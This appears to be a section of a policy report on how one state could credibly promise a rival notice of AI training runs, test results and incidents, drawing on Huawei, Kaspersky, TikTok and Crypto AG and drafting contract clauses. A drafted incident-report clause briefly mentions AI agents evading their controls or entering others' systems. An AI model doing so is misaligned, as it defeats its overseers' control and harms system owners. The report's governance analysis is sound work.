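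Inspectors on a first visit could therefore keep to modest tasks, such as counting chips, looking at the power supply and comparing both with a written declaration. Baker and colleagues list two possible ways to run pilots, which are voluntary commitments by companies and collaboration with testing institutes. A developer could have its own government's testing institute act as State B for a day, then check which secrets the visitors learned. Chemical companies hosted similar trial inspections while diplomats were still negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention.

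## Whether other states believe AI companies tied to a military

Inspectors can count chips and walk through buildings, but for now State B would have to rely on a developer's word for most of the sample promise. It might well doubt that word if the developer also works for State A's armed forces. A developer's denial of a secret training run would persuade State B only if the developer would probably have said something else had there been one.

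### What a denial is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much a denial should count. Suppose State B thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a firm in State A is conducting a secret training run. It asks the firm, and the firm denies it. The new probability is:

P(run | denial) = P(denial | run) × P(run) ÷ [P(denial | run) × P(run) + P(denial | no run) × P(no run)]

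The vertical bar means "given". Now take two invented firms. When there is no secret run, each firm denies one 95 per cent of the time and otherwise declines to comment. When there is a run, an independent firm denies it 20 per cent of the time and a firm under state orders 90 per cent. In 200 such cases, half of them with a secret run, State B would hear:

| | Independent firm | Firm under state orders |
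|---|---|---|
| False denials (100 cases with a run) | 20 | 90 |
| True denials (100 cases without one) | 95 | 95 |
| All denials | 115 | 185 |
| Chance of a run after a denial | 20 ÷ 115, about 17% | 90 ÷ 185, about 49% |

The independent firm's denial cuts State B's estimate from 50 per cent to 17 per cent, while the other firm's denial barely changes it. Both firms are equally truthful when they have nothing to hide. The effects differ only because State B thinks the independent firm is less likely to issue a denial when it does have something to hide.

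A firm usually gains little by inventing a training run or an incident, so a notice under Part 1 or a report under Part 3 is fairly credible even from a military supplier. State B will find it harder to believe the firm's claim that it has nothing more to report.

State B can't look up the figures of 20 and 90, so it has to guess them from laws, contracts and how similar companies have behaved. Other technologies offer some evidence.

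### Huawei's evaluation centre in Britain

In November 2010 the Chinese telecoms company Huawei opened a centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, where experts could examine the equipment it sold to British networks. Huawei owned the centre, but the roughly 40 staff generally needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) approved the programme of work. Ernst & Young accountants checked every year that Huawei's headquarters was not interfering, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021*. The head of the NCSC chaired that board, and a Huawei executive was its deputy chair.

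The HCSEC Oversight Board became less confident as the inspectors learned more. Its *2016 Annual Report* (2016) found that the centre had provided assurance that the risks were "sufficiently mitigated". For 2017–18 the board could offer "only limited assurance". In 2019 the centre completed 42 product evaluations and found critical flaws in some broadband equipment. The board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020) records that Huawei introduced another major problem when it fixed them.

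The NCSC did not believe that the Chinese state had caused the defects. Huawei's rotating chairman, Guo Ping, had already gone further in Huawei (2019), where he treated the board's previous report as confirmation that Huawei's equipment had no backdoors. The inspectors had mainly found careless engineering, which does not rule out a backdoor, and an attacker can use a careless flaw as easily as a deliberate one.

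The inspectors also had to confirm that the code they read in Banbury was the code running in British networks. By the end of 2019 they had done this for only eight product builds. Five versions of Huawei's 5G base station were in use across four operators, and each needed separate analysis. A testing institute would face a similar problem in checking whether a developer released the same model it had submitted for testing.

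In January 2020 Britain barred Huawei from the most sensitive parts of its 5G networks and capped its share of the rest at 35 per cent. In July it ordered the removal of all Huawei 5G equipment by the end of 2027. The UK government's *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027* gives new US sanctions as the reason, because they would force Huawei to replace American technology in its supply chain with substitutes that the National Cyber Security Centre could not vouch for. The US government had also been lobbying Britain for a ban, so the technical reason may not be the whole explanation.

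For almost ten years, then, Britain accepted a supplier it distrusted because it could check the supplier's products. Huawei lost the market even though the inspectors had never caught it lying. The US sanctions also hampered the inspections, because Huawei's British subsidiary was on the sanctions list and the centre had trouble getting testing tools. Huawei moved the centre into a separate company in November 2020 to get around this. A similar arrangement for AI could also fail because of a third country's actions.

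### Kaspersky and TikTok in the United States

The United States has been less willing to let inspection make up for a company's ties to a rival government. In 2017 the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal agencies to remove software made by Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, as Morrison Foerster's *Commerce Issues First-Ever ICTS "Final Determination" Banning Kaspersky Cybersecurity Products* recounts. Kaspersky responded by opening centres where governments and customers could read its source code, starting with Zurich in 2018, and by moving some customer data to Switzerland.

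In June 2024 the Commerce Department banned most of Kaspersky's American business. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024) bases the ban on what Russia could make the company do. Kaspersky did not dispute that it had to comply with requests from the FSB, Russia's security service. The company offered to change its American staffing and operations, but employees in Russia would still have had access to the systems. The bureau also objected that Kaspersky's leaders could rewrite its internal data policies whenever they liked.

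The published decision cites the transparency programme only in a footnote, as evidence that Kaspersky kept North American data on Swiss servers. The bureau used that fact to help show that foreigners had an interest in the business. A confidential appendix deals with the company's proposals in more detail, so outsiders can't tell how seriously officials considered code inspection. Germany's cybersecurity agency had reached a similar view in March 2022, when it advised users to replace Kaspersky's software because Russia could force the company to take part in an attack.

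TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, offered more under a plan called Project Texas, which TikTok priced at about $1.5 billion. The American company Oracle would store American users' data and review TikTok's source code. A separate US subsidiary would manage the sensitive work, and the US government could temporarily shut the platform down in some circumstances. According to the US Supreme Court's opinion in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), ByteDance negotiated with US officials throughout 2021 and 2022, but they never reached a final agreement.

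The government doubted that Oracle could review so much code adequately, and thought that even if Oracle could check every line, China might still exert influence through the platform's commercial features. According to the D.C. Circuit (2024), accepting the plan would "ultimately have relied on the Executive Branch trusting ByteDance". The government admitted that it had no specific intelligence that China had made TikTok manipulate content in the United States, although it said ByteDance had acted on Chinese demands elsewhere. The judges also found it striking that TikTok had never squarely denied manipulating content at China's direction, an omission that counts against a company if it would almost certainly have denied a false claim.

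Congress ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok or face a ban, and the Supreme Court upheld the law. Goldman, in *DC Circuit Says the TikTok Ban Is Censorship, But Upholds It Anyway*, objects that the appeals court accepted conjecture about national security too readily. That is a fair criticism of a ruling on free speech, but governments assessing a rival's companies usually have to rely on conjecture. A change of ownership settled the matter in January 2026, when a joint venture with mostly non-Chinese owners took over TikTok's American operations. A frontier developer could hardly offer State B such a change.

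Both American decisions concerned software on millions of citizens' devices, where a mistake could have done direct harm. Under the sample promise, State B only has to read reports. It can compare a report with its own intelligence, and it loses very little if the report proves false, provided it has not relaxed its precautions in the meantime. State B may therefore accept weaker evidence than the United States wanted from TikTok.

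### Snowden, Crypto AG and RSA

American companies have also lost foreign trust over their links to the government. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked documents showing that the agency obtained foreigners' data from Google, Microsoft and other companies under secret legal orders. The companies denied giving the NSA direct access to their servers. They later offered customers stronger encryption and published counts of government requests for data.

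The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, predicted that US cloud companies would lose between $22 billion and $35 billion over three years. The research firm Forrester suggested that the losses could reach $180 billion. But in 2015 Forrester estimated lost spending on cloud services at just over $500 million for 2014 to 2016, because many customers had taken control of their own encryption instead of leaving. Amazon's cloud sales grew from about $3.1 billion in 2013 to $7.9 billion in 2015, though those figures include American customers.

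Foreign governments reacted more strongly than most businesses. Germany ended a government contract with the American telecoms company Verizon in 2014, and the European Union's highest court struck down an agreement on sending personal data to the United States in 2015. The sales figures show that American cloud services were hard to replace, but they don't show that customers believed the companies' denials. A foreign ministry could similarly use an American AI model every day and still distrust what its developer said about secret training runs.

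Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of encryption machines, offered customers the reputation of a neutral country. The CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service secretly bought the company in 1970 and rigged its machines so they could read customers' messages. More than 120 governments were customers over the years. After the Falklands War in 1982, Argentina suspected that its machines were insecure. The company sent an expert who was secretly working with American intelligence. He said that only an outdated speech scrambler was vulnerable, and Argentina kept buying the company's machines.

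The Soviet Union and China never bought Crypto AG's encryption machines, because they suspected the company's Western ties. Iran jailed one of its salesmen, Hans Bühler, for about nine months in 1992, but he knew nothing of the secret owners, so his denial was sincere. Journalists published the full story in February 2020, and a Swiss parliamentary inquiry then found that Switzerland's intelligence service had known about the secret ownership since 1993. State B would therefore have some reason to doubt even a developer from a neutral country whose staff all seemed honest.

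RSA, an American security company, used an NSA-backed method of generating random numbers as the default in one of its products. Researchers had warned in 2007 that the method could contain a backdoor. Reuters reported in December 2013 that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million under a contract to make it the default. That was more than a third of the relevant division's revenue the previous year. RSA denied ever meaning to weaken its products, and it had already told customers to stop using the method.

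The damage extended to the NSA's later proposals. In 2017 experts from Germany, Japan and Israel, all countries friendly to the United States, resisted two of the NSA's encryption methods in an international standards body, and the agency withdrew all but the strongest versions. The methods may have been sound. The developers' defence agreements invite similar suspicion, because the US government has blacked out much of what it released.

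### What officials say about AI companies

Chinese officials have objected to American developers' military work, but their public complaints are more about weapons and dominance than about the companies' honesty. In March 2026, while the Department of Defense was excluding Anthropic, Chinese defence ministry spokesman Jiang Bin responded to reports that the department had demanded unrestricted access to American companies' AI. He warned against "giving algorithms the power to determine life and death", according to Dawn's *China warns US AI military use can create 'Terminator' world* (2026). He accused no company by name but opposed using a lead in AI to "pursue absolute military dominance", according to TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits*.

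In a September essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing AI development, partly through cooperation with China, and for continuing to limit sales of advanced chips to the country. Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded by criticising "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reported that the state newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told WYSO that Beijing would naturally ask what cooperation on safety meant while Washington restricted its access to computing power.

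US officials also describe Chinese companies as tied to a military. In January 2025 the Department of Defense added Tencent, the battery maker CATL and the chipmaker Changxin Memory to its list of companies linked to China's military. The listing triggered no automatic restrictions, but Beijing demanded its reversal, according to Mail.ru's *КНР потребовала от США исключить Tencent из списка связанных с армией компаний* (2025). Vice President JD Vance warned other countries that AI partnerships with authoritarian regimes would tie them to a master that seeks to infiltrate their information systems, according to Trend's *Čína sa ohradila voči politizácii technológií a obchodu*. In June 2025 a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek was helping China's military and intelligence services.

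The accusations continued in September 2026, when the FBI, the NSA and CISA said that Chinese developers had made "aggressive, malicious" efforts to copy the abilities of American models. China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless. Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) shows that the ministry was still protesting against American measures in October.

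In Europe, the main public worry has been dependence on American suppliers in general. In June 2025 a French senator asked Microsoft France's legal director, Anton Carniaux, whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to the US government without French consent. Carniaux said under oath that he could not, but that it had never happened. In December 2025 the Swiss magazine Republik reported on an internal Swiss army assessment of the American data company Palantir. The assessment concluded that the army could not rule out American access to its data. Palantir disputed this.

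Carniaux's answer is credible because it was bad for his employer. It also shows why laws matter when State B estimates how often a company would lie. China's intelligence law gives Americans a reason to make that estimate high for Chinese developers. A lower estimate is reasonable for an American developer, which has no equally broad duty to help intelligence agencies and can sue its government, as Anthropic did. But a Chinese official who knows that OpenAI has engineers with security clearances working with US military commands might not make the estimate much lower.

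### The case for a company close to its government

An independent company may not know about every secret run in State A. Suppose half of all possible secret runs would take place in a government laboratory that the company knows nothing about. It would sincerely deny such a run 95 per cent of the time. It falsely denies the runs it does know about 20 per cent of the time, so its overall false-denial rate is 57.5 per cent. After its denial, the chance of a secret run somewhere in State A is about 38 per cent, compared with 17 per cent if the company knew about every run. That is still lower than the 49 per cent for a company tied to the military, but most of the advantage of independence is gone. For the same reason, Bühler's honesty did not help Iran.

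A government also has more to lose from a lie that other states can trace to it. If an independent developer misled State B, State A could blame the company and carry on. In May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and NASA, a civilian agency, issued a cover story about a missing weather aircraft. Nikita Khrushchev then revealed that the Soviets had captured the pilot alive, and a summit in Paris collapsed within days. The episode shows that a civilian speaker may lie for the military, but also that the government suffers the consequences when the lie is exposed.

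This argument works only if State B is likely to discover the lie. The Soviet Union had the wreckage and the pilot, whereas State B might never find a hidden training run. It would be more likely to detect runs that lead to a public product, because it could compare the model with the notices it had already received.

Arms control offers the strongest argument for accepting military suppliers. The Soviet Union never had to decide whether the contractor Hercules was independent of the Pentagon, because Soviet inspectors watched the gate of its plant. Each side could let its contractors take part because the other side did not have to trust what those contractors said.

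By the same arithmetic, inspection can make up for a lack of trust. Suppose the firm under state orders denies a secret run, and State B then makes a visit that would uncover such a run 80 per cent of the time and never raises a false alarm. Inspectors would miss the secret run in 18 of the 90 cases where the denial is false, and would find nothing in all 95 cases where it is true. If the visit finds nothing, the chance of a secret run therefore falls to 18 ÷ 113, or about 16 per cent, slightly lower than after a denial from the independent firm with no inspection.

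Inspectors cannot yet promise an 80 per cent chance of finding a hidden training run at an AI company. If the chance were 30 per cent, a state that began with even odds that the company was hiding a run would still put the probability at about 40 per cent after an inspection found nothing. Until inspection methods improve, a developer's military ties will probably matter more to other states than a rocket manufacturer's did.

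### Whether Anthropic's refusal raised its credibility abroad

Anthropic publicly refused to allow two military uses of Claude and says the resulting exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business. A company that was only pretending to be independent would be unlikely to give up so much business to look independent, so the refusal should somewhat lower State B's estimate of the chance that Anthropic would lie if ordered to. If that estimate fell from 90 per cent to 60, State B would put the chance of a secret run at 39 per cent after a denial from Anthropic, instead of 49.

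A larger change would be hard to justify. Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude in certain ways, but it has never publicly refused an order to keep a secret. It had been willing to support foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, which a rival state would especially dislike. It also withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from Britain's testing institute after a request, not an order, from the White House. If Anthropic cooperates with its government against a close ally's wishes, State B can expect at least as much cooperation against itself.

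The government's reaction may also have made other developers less believable. Duffy, in *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, argues that safety commitments in military contracts can be trusted only as far as the government is willing to respect them. She thinks American technology companies depend on foreign trust that they are free from government influence. Foreign customers have now seen the US government try to cut off a company for refusing its demands. A developer that saw this might be more willing to issue a false denial if officials asked for one, and State B would have to take that into account.

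There is little sign so far that the refusal impressed Beijing. In March, Jiang used the dispute to criticise the US military, and by September Chinese officials and state media were attacking Amodei over his views on China. But public attacks are a poor guide to private judgements, and Chinese analysts may well have noticed that an American developer took its own defence ministry to court. Allies that buy Claude have more reason to value the refusal, particularly because one of the two uses Anthropic rejected, lethal autonomous warfare, could affect people in any country. Its refusal to allow the other, mass surveillance of Americans, does not protect foreigners.

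## What a contract would have to say to support a promise to another state

State B has more reason to believe a developer's report if the developer owes it under a contract and would lose something by withholding it. No published American contract or template contains all four duties that the sample promise needs, though a few clauses come close. The drafts below are invented, use plain words, and treat the United States as State A.

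### Notice of training runs

> Every three months, the developer will send the contracting office a list of the training runs above 10^26 operations that it plans to start in the next six months, or a statement that it plans none. It will confirm each run 30 days before it starts, and report within two days if a smaller run grows past that size. The government may tell State B the month and approximate size of each run. The developer will pay an agreed sum for each day that a notice is late.

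The limit is the one in Biden's 2023 order. A fixed limit weakens over time because, as Scher and colleagues point out, better algorithms and data let developers train more capable models with the same amount of computing. The contract should therefore let officials lower the limit, perhaps once a year.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes reporting rules for a hypothetical government-run AI project. It would require regular reports, plus extra ones when a model shows a listed ability or when "effective compute" (compute adjusted for better algorithms) grows by a set factor. According to the paper, OpenAI's safety framework called for new tests at every doubling of effective compute, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. A threefold increase would trigger only OpenAI's rule, so a contract covering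 all three companies would have to set a single factor.

No existing contract term imposes this duty. The closest model is a regulation that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 but did not finalize, which would have required quarterly reports.

### Test summaries

> At least five working days before releasing a model, the developer will send the testing institute one page on its dangerous-capability tests. The page will list the model version, the tests, their dates and each result as a broad band, and will state whether the safeguards were on. The government may give the page to State B. If the page is late, the developer will delay the release by the same number of days.

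Most developers would worry more about a delayed launch than about a fine. The developer writes the page itself, so a staff shortage at the institute would not delay the release.

The nearest published model is NIST's *Cooperative Research and Development Agreement* (2018), the standards agency's template for joint research with companies. The institute's agreements with developers may be quite different. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the ones with OpenAI and Anthropic "updated MOUs" (memoranda of understanding).

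Under the template, NIST and the company exchange all the data their joint work produces. But they promise only "reasonable efforts", and the company gives NIST no more confidential information than the research plan requires. NIST may use that information only for the plan, and generally needs the company's written consent before showing it to anyone else. Federal law also protects trade secrets that an agency obtains through such research. CCDC, a US Army research command, cited that law when it withheld parts of its agreement with Lockheed Martin.

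A score that NIST measured itself is arguably not the company's confidential information, although NIST needed the company's model to get it. The company would still have 30 days to review the text before NIST published the score. The result of a test that ended ten days before a launch might therefore stay unpublished until 20 days after the launch. The template has an appendix for changes to its terms, which the two sides could use to consent to the one-page summary in advance.

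### Incident reports

> The developer will telephone a named government duty officer within 24 hours of having good reason to think that one of its AI agents has seriously evaded its controls or entered someone else's system without permission. It will report what it knows, even if that is incomplete, and send a full account within 30 days. The government may pass the first report, and a summary of the second, to State B. The developer will pay an agreed sum for each day a report is late, but nothing for an early report that turns out to be wrong.

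The 24-hour limit leaves the government two days to check the report before State B's 72 hours run out. In the Medicare case, OpenAI would have had to telephone by 13 August at the latest, about four weeks before it emailed Australia.

The defence department's clause and GSA's final clause already have a 72-hour deadline, but they apply only when certain government information is at risk. The October definition of a control incident provides most of the wording needed for a broader trigger. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents at critical infrastructure in 2022, and that four years later nobody has settled which incidents count. An annex of worked examples would help avoid the same problem. It could list the Medicare breach as an incident that counts, and an agent deleting files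 inside its own test environment as one that does not.

*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* also proposes that governments warn each other when criminals or other non-state actors steal a model's weights. Theft is not loss of control, so neither this clause nor Part 3 of the sample promise would cover it.

### Visits

> Once a year, on 30 days' notice, the developer will admit up to six visitors from State B to a site named in the contract. It may reject individual visitors, and it may cover sensitive equipment if it offers another way to check what the cover hides. The visitors may take home a written record after the developer has read it. If the developer cancels a visit, it will offer a new date within 30 days or pay an agreed sum.

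No standard American contract term comes close to requiring a developer to admit another state's inspectors. The inspectors admitted under foreign-investment agreements work for the US government. Even if the developer consents, the visit may need an export licence, because showing controlled technical information to a foreign visitor can count as an export. State A should settle the licence before it promises the visit.

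### What a court could do about a breach

A contract can set in advance the damages for a breach. American courts generally enforce the agreed sum if it was a reasonable forecast of a loss that is hard to measure, and strike it down if it is a penalty. Damage to relations with a rival is hard to measure, but a government would struggle to show how it forecast any particular figure. English courts have been more flexible since 2015. They ask whether the sum is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest, and keeping a promise to another state might well count as one.

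A sum a court would accept may be too small to matter. For a company with annual revenue of $65 billion, a charge of $1 million a day equals about eight minutes of revenue.

A judge can also order a party to do what it promised, usually when money would not be an adequate remedy, and this suits these duties well. An order to hand over existing test results is simple, but a court would find it hard to supervise an order to run new tests properly. The main difficulty is speed. In March 2026, Anthropic waited 17 days for its first ruling against the Department of Defense, which was quick. A court might therefore be able to enforce a duty to give notice 30 days before a training run, but not a duty to telephone within 24 hours.

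The NIST template provides for neither remedy. Unresolved disputes go to the people who signed the agreement, and if they can't agree, either side may end it immediately. A company that refused to report could therefore soon escape the duty by ending the agreement.

### Why State B could not sue the developer

State B would have no right to enforce the contract, because it would not be a party to it. It could still have access to American courts. The US Supreme Court acknowledged in *Pfizer v. Government of India* (1978) that foreign governments can generally sue there if the United States recognises them and is not at war with them.

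An outsider can usually enforce an American contract only if the parties meant to give it that right, and courts are reluctant to find that intention in government contracts. In *Astra USA v. Santa Clara County* (2011), a county that ran health clinics sued drug companies for overcharging under price agreements the companies had signed with the federal government. The clinics were supposed to benefit from the lower prices, but the Supreme Court held that the county could not sue, partly because Congress had left enforcement to the government. English law lets an outsider enforce a term meant to benefit it, but the parties can exclude this right and often do.

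State A could expressly give State B a right to sue the developer, but this would be unwise. In an American lawsuit, State B could demand the developer's internal documents and might learn far more than the sample promise offers. Few developers would sign such a contract. State B's only realistic claim is therefore against State A, for failing to enforce its contract with the developer.

### A developer withdraws before a training run

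Suppose five developers have signed, and on 1 March one gives 30 days' notice that it is leaving. It plans to start a large training run on 1 June.

The NIST template lets either side leave this way. The articles on confidentiality, inventions, licences and liability survive the agreement, but the duty to do the research does not. That is the reverse of what the sample promise needs. On 31 March the developer would stop owing reports, while State A would still have to keep the old ones confidential. The developer would never have to confirm the June run, because that confirmation was not due until 2 May.

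State A therefore needs a different survival clause, under which the reporting duties last for a year after a developer leaves. The clause should also let State A keep sharing what it has already received and tell State B that the developer has left. The standard federal audit clause for negotiated contracts is a partial precedent, since it has long kept contractors' cost records open to officials for three years after final payment. Developers would probably want extra payment for the additional year. State A would also have to agree that the duties survive if it ends the contract for its own convenience.

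Even without that clause, the quarterly list might help, because a list filed on 1 January should have included the June run unless the developer planned the run after filing it.

### A developer never sells to the government

A developer that sells only to businesses and consumers has no contract with State A. State A can tell State B what is public about that developer, such as the reports California requires, and whatever its own agencies have found out and are willing to release.

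The government might learn a little more from a cloud company that sells to it and also rents chips to the developer. A contract could require the cloud company to report any customer using more than a stated number of chips. That would show roughly how much computing the developer was renting, but not what it was for. The cloud company's contracts with its customers might forbid such reports, and the reports would not cover a developer with its own data centres.

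The table shows what State A could honestly say about training runs in each situation.

| Situation | What State A can truthfully tell State B |
|---|---|
| A developer has left, but its duties last another year | "One of the five has left. It must still report to us until next March, and it plans a large run in June." |
| It has left with no further duties, but had filed its January list | "One of the five has left. In January it planned a large run for June. We have no right to know whether that has changed." |
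| It has left with no further duties, and its January list did not mention the run | "One of the five has left. The other four report no planned runs. We can't speak for the fifth." |
| A sixth developer has never signed | "Five developers report to us. At least one other does not, and we can't rule out a run there." |

In the last three situations, State A can't truthfully promise notice of *any* run above the threshold. It could instead attach a list of the developers its promise covers and commit to updating the list within a week of any change. State A could also truthfully promise to try to give notice, but State B would then not know which companies were not covered.

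### Three ways to repair the gap

State A could offer every developer identical terms that take effect only when all of them have signed, so that none reveals more than its rivals. But the most reluctant company can then weaken the terms for everyone, or block them by not signing.

The White House accord applies the same wording to six companies but requires no reports to the government. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, conclude that American and Chinese developers do not currently provide the information that an incident channel would need. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* is more hopeful about the access process under Trump's June order, which it treats as something Washington can bring to talks with Beijing. But that process is voluntary, and its terms are secret.

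The second repair is a standby statute. Developers with a contract would keep it, and any company that withdrew would owe the same reports by law, so it would gain little by leaving. Congress would have to pass the statute, and officials would face some hard decisions about when it applies, since a company that submits empty reports has not formally withdrawn. The statute would not cover a developer that never signed a contract, unless it applied to every developer without an agreement in force.

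Australia has tried something similar for news. Under a 2021 law, its government can impose bargaining rules on a digital platform, after considering whether the platform has made enough deals with publishers. Google and Facebook signed deals, and the government did not use the power. In 2024, Facebook's owner, Meta, said it would not renew its deals, and the government proposed a new charge on platforms instead of imposing the rules. The threat of imposed rules can lead companies to sign deals, but they may not renew them if they doubt that the government will act.

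The closest American proposal is the FRONTIER Act, a July 2026 bill that would bind large developers from the start. They would have to report incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). The deadline is 72 hours, down from 15 days in an earlier draft, and three of the four kinds of reportable incident require no actual harm (*Congress moves at tech pace*). The commerce secretary could suspend a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", and defying the suspension would carry penalties (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026).

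The bill involves major political trade-offs. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the June draft on which the bill is based would have blocked certain state AI laws for three years. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that federal rules would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. State B might then lose some public reports it can read today. Some in the industry objected to the draft's audit and data-sharing provisions, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. OpenAI supports mandatory outside audits but has not endorsed the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. In September the bill's Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November and thought a floor vote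 was possible in December.

A statute can also be weaker than it looks. The Institute for Security and Technology criticises a proposed framework that would require CAISI to evaluate every frontier model before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline, so the requirement would be nearly meaningless if CAISI were understaffed.

As a third repair, companies could make the same commitment directly to both states. This requires no sale, so it could cover a developer that never sells to the government. However, State A would give up some control over what a rival learns. The commitment would normally be voluntary, though an American regulator might treat a false public pledge as a deceptive business practice.

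Companies have already made joint pledges to several governments. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and China's Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), promised to publish safety frameworks. They also agreed to share more detailed information with trusted parties such as their home governments, which leaves out the rival state. A 2026 framework from Z.ai and Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, could also be a starting point. According to Lee and Hedlin, it sorts models into green (safe to publish), yellow (needing a staged or restricted release) and red (held back by the developer for review). An American and a Chinese developer could each promise to tell both governments whenever a model was rated red.

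A survival clause is the easiest protection to obtain against a sudden withdrawal, and State A can negotiate it with one developer at a time. If a developer refuses to sign anything, only a statute would give State A a right to that developer's information.

### Would Congress see the promise?

The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 requires the Secretary of State to send Congress the international agreements that a president makes without submitting them to the Senate as treaties. Congress extended the act in 2022 to "qualifying non-binding instruments". The secretary must now send the texts every month, with the legal authority for each, and publish many of them at least every 120 days. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) lists classified texts and certain military matters among the exceptions to publication.

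A non-binding text with a foreign government qualifies if it could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact on US foreign policy, or if the chair or senior minority member of either foreign affairs committee makes a written request for it. The factors for judging significance in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Coordination, Reporting and Publication of International Agreements* (2023) include importance to relations with another country and the interest of Congress or the public. A written promise from the Treasury or State Department to tell China about American training runs would almost certainly meet them. The State Department has already reported a political understanding on the military use of AI.

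But the act exempts non-binding instruments that officials sign, bring into effect or implement under the authorities of the Department of Defense, the armed forces or an intelligence agency. If the sample promise depended on the NSA's powers, for example through the access process, the administration could argue that it did not have to report the promise, even if a diplomat had signed it.

A non-binding understanding that two presidents reached only in conversation might also never go to Congress, because the act requires officials to write down oral agreements only if they are binding.

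Congress could receive the promise to State B without any of the contracts with developers needed to keep it. A contract governed only by American law is not an international agreement under the regulation, and a memorandum between CAISI and an American company normally involves no foreign party.

The statement of legal authority would not fill that gap. For every non-binding instrument in its published reports through July 2026, the State Department cited only the president's constitutional power to conduct foreign affairs. That power lets a president make the promise, but it does not give officials a right to a developer's test results.
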